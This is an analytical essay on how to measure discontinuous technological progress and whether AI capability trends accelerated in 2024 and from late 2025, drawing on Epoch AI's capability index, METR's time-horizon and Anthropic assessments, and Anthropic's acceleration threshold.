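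A hyperbola fits the tonnage well, and on that curve there are no discontinuities of more than ten years. The formula is

tonnage = (1/(c·year + d))^(1/3)

where c and d are constants. As the year advances, c·year + d shrinks towards zero, so tonnage grows ever faster, and in about 1869 the formula gives an infinitely large ship. A ship launched in 1860 can therefore be at most nine years ahead of the curve, whatever its size, and nine years is the figure for *Warrior*. The hyperbola could not have shown more than about ten years for any of the last four of the eleven discontinuities, which date from 1859 to 1867. The seven earlier ones are better evidence for the curve, because there was still room for them to exceed ten years and they didn't. On the other hand, AI Impacts chose the hyperbola after seeing the data, and ships obviously didn't become infinite in 1869.

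Sempere found a similar problem with the record time for travelling around the world, in *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*. He measured each jump twice, first assuming that the record falls by a constant number of days per year and then that it falls by a constant percentage:

| Year | Advance | Years ahead, constant days | Years ahead, constant percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1586 | Later explorers | 203 | 240 |
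| 1870 | Liners and trains | 740 | 1,986 |
| 1931 | Aircraft | 11 | 40.5 |
| 1961 | Yuri Gagarin's orbit | 1 | 27.5 |

Gagarin's flight is right on trend if travel times were falling by a fixed amount each year, but almost three decades early if they were falling by a fixed percentage. The percentage trend is more sensible, since the other would soon have predicted negative travel times. But that argument depends on how travel times behave, and the measure itself can't determine which trend to use.

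### Why a slow start makes the numbers large

AI Impacts divides by the old slope to get the size of a discontinuity in years, so an advance counts for more years when earlier progress was slow. Columbus's second voyage crossed the Atlantic at 5.8 knots and counts as a 1,465-year discontinuity in how fast a military force could make the crossing. The intercontinental missile of 1957, at about 10,000 knots, counts as a discontinuity of about 500 years, because aircraft had made the trend much steeper by then.

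The ten-year threshold is therefore much harder to reach in a fast field than in a slow one. For a quantity that grows by 0.5% a year, roughly the rate behind *Warrior*'s 77 years, ten years of progress is a gain of 5%. For one that doubles every year, it is a factor of 1,024. A commenter on Sempere's post made a similar calculation for AI. If a secret American project had spent about a trillion dollars on AI when the largest known projects cost about a hundred million, it would have been slightly under four years ahead of the trend in computing power at the time, so even a ten-thousandfold leap would not have counted as a discontinuity. AI could therefore have had jumps that most people would consider enormous without any of them reaching ten years.

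### What counts as discontinuous AI progress

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* applies the same definition to AI, so an advance is discontinuous if it pushes some metric well above what past progress would predict. Whether a system qualifies depends on the metric. Commenters on Sempere's post disagreed about GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020. It had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), about ten times as many as the largest model a few months earlier. But its accuracy at predicting text was close to what you would predict for its size from earlier, smaller models.

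The researcher Paul Christiano is the best-known advocate of the view that AI progress will be continuous, but he doesn't mean that it will be slow. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recounts that he defines a slow takeoff as one in which world economic output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Either doubling would be extremely fast by historical standards.

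AI Impacts' method could classify a doubling of output over four years as a discontinuity or not, depending on how often someone measures it. If output had been growing by 3% a year, a doubling equals about 23 years of progress at that rate. A single measurement at the end of the four years would put output about 19 years ahead of the trend, which counts as a discontinuity, but a measurement after the first year would put it less than five years ahead, which doesn't. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) therefore asks anyone who applies the idea of sudden change to a technology's capabilities to specify the attribute, the benchmark and the time resolution.

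The post *Continuity assumptions* illustrates this with a picture of a cliff that is very steep but still continuous, and looks like a single step from far away. Continuity matters for safety if people can learn from systems slightly weaker than the dangerous ones, but a steep enough slope may leave no time for that. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* suggests that smooth progress could well reach a given level sooner than progress with a sudden jump, because AI would help improve AI throughout.

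Another commenter on Sempere's post considered the distinction almost useless for judging risk. The commenter argued that nearly any development fits a smooth curve given enough hindsight and enough variables, and that it would be better to ask whether the effects were sudden for the people who had to respond. European ships improved over centuries, but their arrival was sudden for the Aztecs, who hadn't known about the improvements.

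## Whether AI progress has broken its trend

Even the largest recent advances in AI were only months ahead of their trend, so AI Impacts' ten-year threshold has little bearing on the current dispute. That dispute is about whether the pace of progress changed, first in 2024 and again from late 2025.

Most of the evidence comes from three measures. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has its own version, the AECI, which adds internal benchmarks and uses a different scale. The time horizon, from the evaluation group METR, is how long humans take to do the tasks that a model completes half the time.

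### The speed-up of 2024

Epoch AI scored 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and kept the 17 that had set a record. It then made a joined fit, in which the line can bend but not jump, at each of 5,000 possible breakpoints. In the best fit, the slope rises from 8.3 points a year to 15.5 on 8 April 2024. This fit has a lower, and therefore better, BIC than a single straight line (47.0 against 50.4), even with the breakpoint date counted as an estimated parameter.

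To see how much this depended on particular models, Epoch resampled its data at random and refitted the lines. The 90% interval was 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio of the two slopes and March 2023 to August 2024 for the breakpoint. A forum analysis that dropped points at random got breakpoints from the start of 2023 to May 2024. Progress probably sped up, but the change can't be dated to within a year from these fits.

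The date matters because Epoch connects the change with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first two, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024, a few weeks after Epoch's interval for the breakpoint ends. The joined fit may be responsible for the mismatch, because forcing the two lines to meet tends to put the bend too early when the level also jumps. In a September 2026 update, Epoch AI fitted separate lines to the record-setting reasoning models, which gained 14 points a year, and to the other record-setters, which gained 6. On the day o1-preview came out, the reasoning line was at 137.3 and the other line at about 132.6, a level change of 4.7 points, or nearly nine months of progress at the slower rate. The two lines, extended backwards, meet in February 2024, seven months before anyone could use a reasoning model.

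Reasoning models may not be the whole explanation, though. Among non-reasoning models, the record barely moved in the year after GPT-4 came out in March 2023, then rose 11 points between February 2024 and February 2025. Either progress among these models sped up too, or GPT-4 had been so far ahead that its rivals needed a year to catch up.

Epoch's first analysis had not compared the bend with a smooth curve, which can look similar. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola, on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of the time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index built from a coding benchmark called WeirdML. Epoch fitted each curve to the early data, checked its predictions for the following six months, then added the next observation and repeated the process. Extra parameters help a curve in this test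 only if they improve its predictions.

Three of the four measures had sped up. Across those three, the best predictor was a pair of independent lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. There was a jump between the lines, and the slope for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the test supports an acceleration more strongly than a sudden break. Epoch also chose its eight candidates after the speed-up was visible, and testing on later data doesn't fully correct for that.

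The exception was WeirdML, where a single straight line predicted best. It gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't focused on. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, too few to detect a break reliably. The three measures on which progress sped up mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer and companies can easily reward a model for getting it right. Progress on tasks without checkable answers may not have sped up as much.

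### Was Claude Mythos a jump?

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which scored far above the company's earlier models. Anthropic calculated that its rate of progress had risen to 1.86 or 4.28 times the earlier rate, depending on where it placed the breakpoint.

An estimate can vary this much when a single high score sits at the end of a series. Mythos scored 5.8 points above the old trend line, which rose 13.6 points a year. A line drawn to that score from the point on the old trend a year earlier would climb 19.4 points a year, 1.4 times the old rate. A line drawn to the same score from the point on the old trend three months earlier would climb 36.8 points a year, 2.7 times the old rate.

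A jump of 5.8 points equals about five months of past progress. Claude Opus 4.7, released later in April, was only 1.0 point above the old line. If Anthropic's rate had doubled in October 2025, a typical model six months later would have been 6.8 points above that line. Opus 4.7 therefore looked like good evidence for a jump.

Mythos also belonged to a new family of models, larger than the earlier Opus models. Training one unusually large model gets a company a better score, but its next models may not improve any faster. On the other hand, Opus 4.7 was no longer Anthropic's best model, so a comparison with it could miss faster progress among the best models. There were too few models after any plausible breakpoint to tell from the public scores whether the trend had broken.

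### What METR found at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data, including scores for unreleased models. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR estimated AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The data site Globaia gives the rates as about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 since.

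METR got ratios from 1.1 to 2.9 when it did the analysis in other reasonable ways. The low end is well below the 95% interval, because a confidence interval doesn't include uncertainty about which analysis to run. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised by a ratio of 1.3 or 3.

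The unreleased models are the main evidence against a jump alone. If Mythos had been a one-off, later models should have stayed a fixed distance above the old trend line. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models are consistent with a one-off jump but argues that the unreleased models are not. The size of the gain also counts against a jump alone, because a year at 29 points instead of 15 adds 14 points beyond the old trend, more than twice the 5.8 points by which Mythos had exceeded it.

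The trend may still have both jumped and steepened. The forum commenter dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits quite well. Two of the unreleased models have the same dates as public ones, and dprkay thinks each pair is two versions of the same underlying model. If so, the unreleased models' scores add less information than scores from two independently trained models would.

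When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. That figure may be more accurate if Anthropic was behind its rivals in 2025, since part of its rapid gain would then have come from catching up. But if rivals had tuned their earlier models more closely to these benchmarks, those models' scores were too high and 1.4 is too low.

The ECI shows less sign of a second break. In Epoch's September update, one straight line fits the record-setting reasoning models from September 2024 to June 2026. Projected to 12 November 2026, that line reaches 168.0, with a 90% prediction interval from 164.5 to 174.1. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 that month, about five months ahead of the line and at the upper edge of the interval. One such score is suggestive, but Epoch recalculates the whole index as it adds models, which can shift scores by a few points.

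### What caused the speed-up

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the overall pace has doubled, AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of about 2^0.8, or 1.7. METR thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025, when the pace first picked up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change.

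Ruling out compute doesn't show that AI caused the faster progress, because people may have found better training methods. METR had more evidence on this point, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders can't check the inference that AI was the cause. METR also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

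*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) roughly estimates how much more productive researchers would have to become to double the pace of AI progress. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and didn't see the unredacted version. Capabilities depend on training compute as well as on better methods, so doubling the pace through methods alone requires finding them two to three times as fast. Finding methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power stays fixed, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour, so labour must become four to nine times as productive. Cotra raises this to about ten because the easy discoveries run out sooner. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times from internal models, which is consistent with this estimate, but people's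 impressions of their own productivity are weak evidence.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2024) offers a different explanation in a running thread, *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. The 2024 speed-up in the ECI was a speed-up at OpenAI, which then held the record for most of the following period. Anthropic's models didn't speed up until late 2025, when their slope roughly doubled, much as OpenAI's had a year earlier. Each company has therefore sped up once, by about the same factor, and large-scale reasoning training could explain both cases if Anthropic adopted it later. AI research assistants weren't good enough in 2024 for anyone to credit them with that year's speed-up.

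Epoch's scores allow a partial check of nostalgebraist's explanation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first Anthropic model that Epoch counts as a reasoning model, came out in February 2025 and scored 7.5 points higher than Anthropic's best model from four months earlier. Anthropic's best score then rose only 5.1 points over the next seven months. So reasoning training at first produced a jump in Anthropic's scores but no lasting change in slope. The explanation requires large-scale reasoning training to have arrived some months later, which is plausible but can't be confirmed from the scores.

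If AI assistance is the cause, OpenAI should have sped up a second time, since it has capable models too. Its best ECI score rose by 12.8 points a year from September 2024 to October 2025, and then by 21 points a year until April 2026. But the model it released in July didn't beat the April record, so extending the series to July lowers the later rate to 15 points a year. Whether OpenAI's trend appears to break a second time therefore depends on whether the series ends in April or July.

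Data on an earlier stage of training show a change at OpenAI more clearly. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, discuss figures that OpenAI published for 13 models, all measured on the same code from its own codebase. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Reasoning training normally comes after pretraining, so it can't directly explain the faster drop. Possible explanations include larger training runs, better data, and new methods found by people or AI systems. With only 13 models spread over four years, a few strong recent ones may account for most of the difference between the two rates.

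The faster pace may hold steady or keep rising. In a feedback loop, better models speed up the research that produces the next ones, so the line should curve upwards. A one-time improvement in methods could leave a new straight line. Globaia reports that METR's data fit both patterns. Under the model used by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, a feedback loop would bring four to five years' worth of past progress in 2027, and a steady doubled pace would bring two.

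### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for when AI has dramatically accelerated progress. As Cotra describes it, the threshold is met only if the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The increase must also be plausibly due to AI automating research, rather than to more compute or other inputs.

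In August 2026, Anthropic said in the public version of its Risk Report that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one indicator in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

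Cotra used METR's assessment to conclude that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Anthropic had said in its stock market filing only that it might do so imminently, but in an amended filing on 10 November it said it had already crossed it. It based this claim on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on its observations of current ones.

That wording avoids a difficult statistical question. The 95% interval for METR's benchmark estimate starts at 1.5, so the estimate can't establish that progress has doubled. METR's baseline is also the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy uses the fastest sustained pace before AI made much difference. If some earlier stretch was faster than that average, the ratio under the policy's baseline is below 1.9.

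### Capability has no natural unit

Nobody knows whether going from 150 to 160 on the ECI is as big an improvement as going from 130 to 140. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If the scale were stretched so that every point above 150 counted double, the models would stay in the same order, but each company's rate of progress would appear to double as it passed 150. The AECI is a version of the same index, so both could contain the same distortion, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

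The scores do have some meaning beyond rank. Epoch's mathematics index, for example, uses the model

log-odds of a correct answer = a(θ − b)

where θ is the AI model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Each added point of ability multiplies the odds of solving a given question by the same factor. However, no single question is informative across the whole range, because strong models always solve the easy ones and weak models never solve the hard ones. The index has to link them through models that took both, and errors in that linking can stretch part of the scale.

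Comparing companies helps distinguish a real speed-up in 2024 from a stretched scale. If the scale were stretched above about 130, Anthropic's line should also have steepened when Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached that score in June 2024, but it didn't. The comparison doesn't help for late 2025, because OpenAI and Anthropic both reached 150 between August and November, so a stretched scale and a real speed-up would look alike.

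The time horizon has a natural unit, an hour of human work, which is the same length at any level. Epoch AI found that the time horizon's growth rate rose by 40% around October 2024, which supports the earlier break. The time horizon is less useful for testing the later break because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models reached about 17 hours by April 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR also warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

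Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. As Anthropic becomes a larger share of the total, the combined growth rate rises even if neither company's growth speeds up.

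*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At an 80% success rate, the time horizons extrapolated from ECI scores were 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured internally and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant ratio wouldn't affect the growth rate, so these figures alone don't refute an acceleration. Naam's stronger evidence is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolation predicts, which widened the gap. Those four months overlap with the period in which METR found Anthropic's benchmark scores rising at nearly double their old rate.
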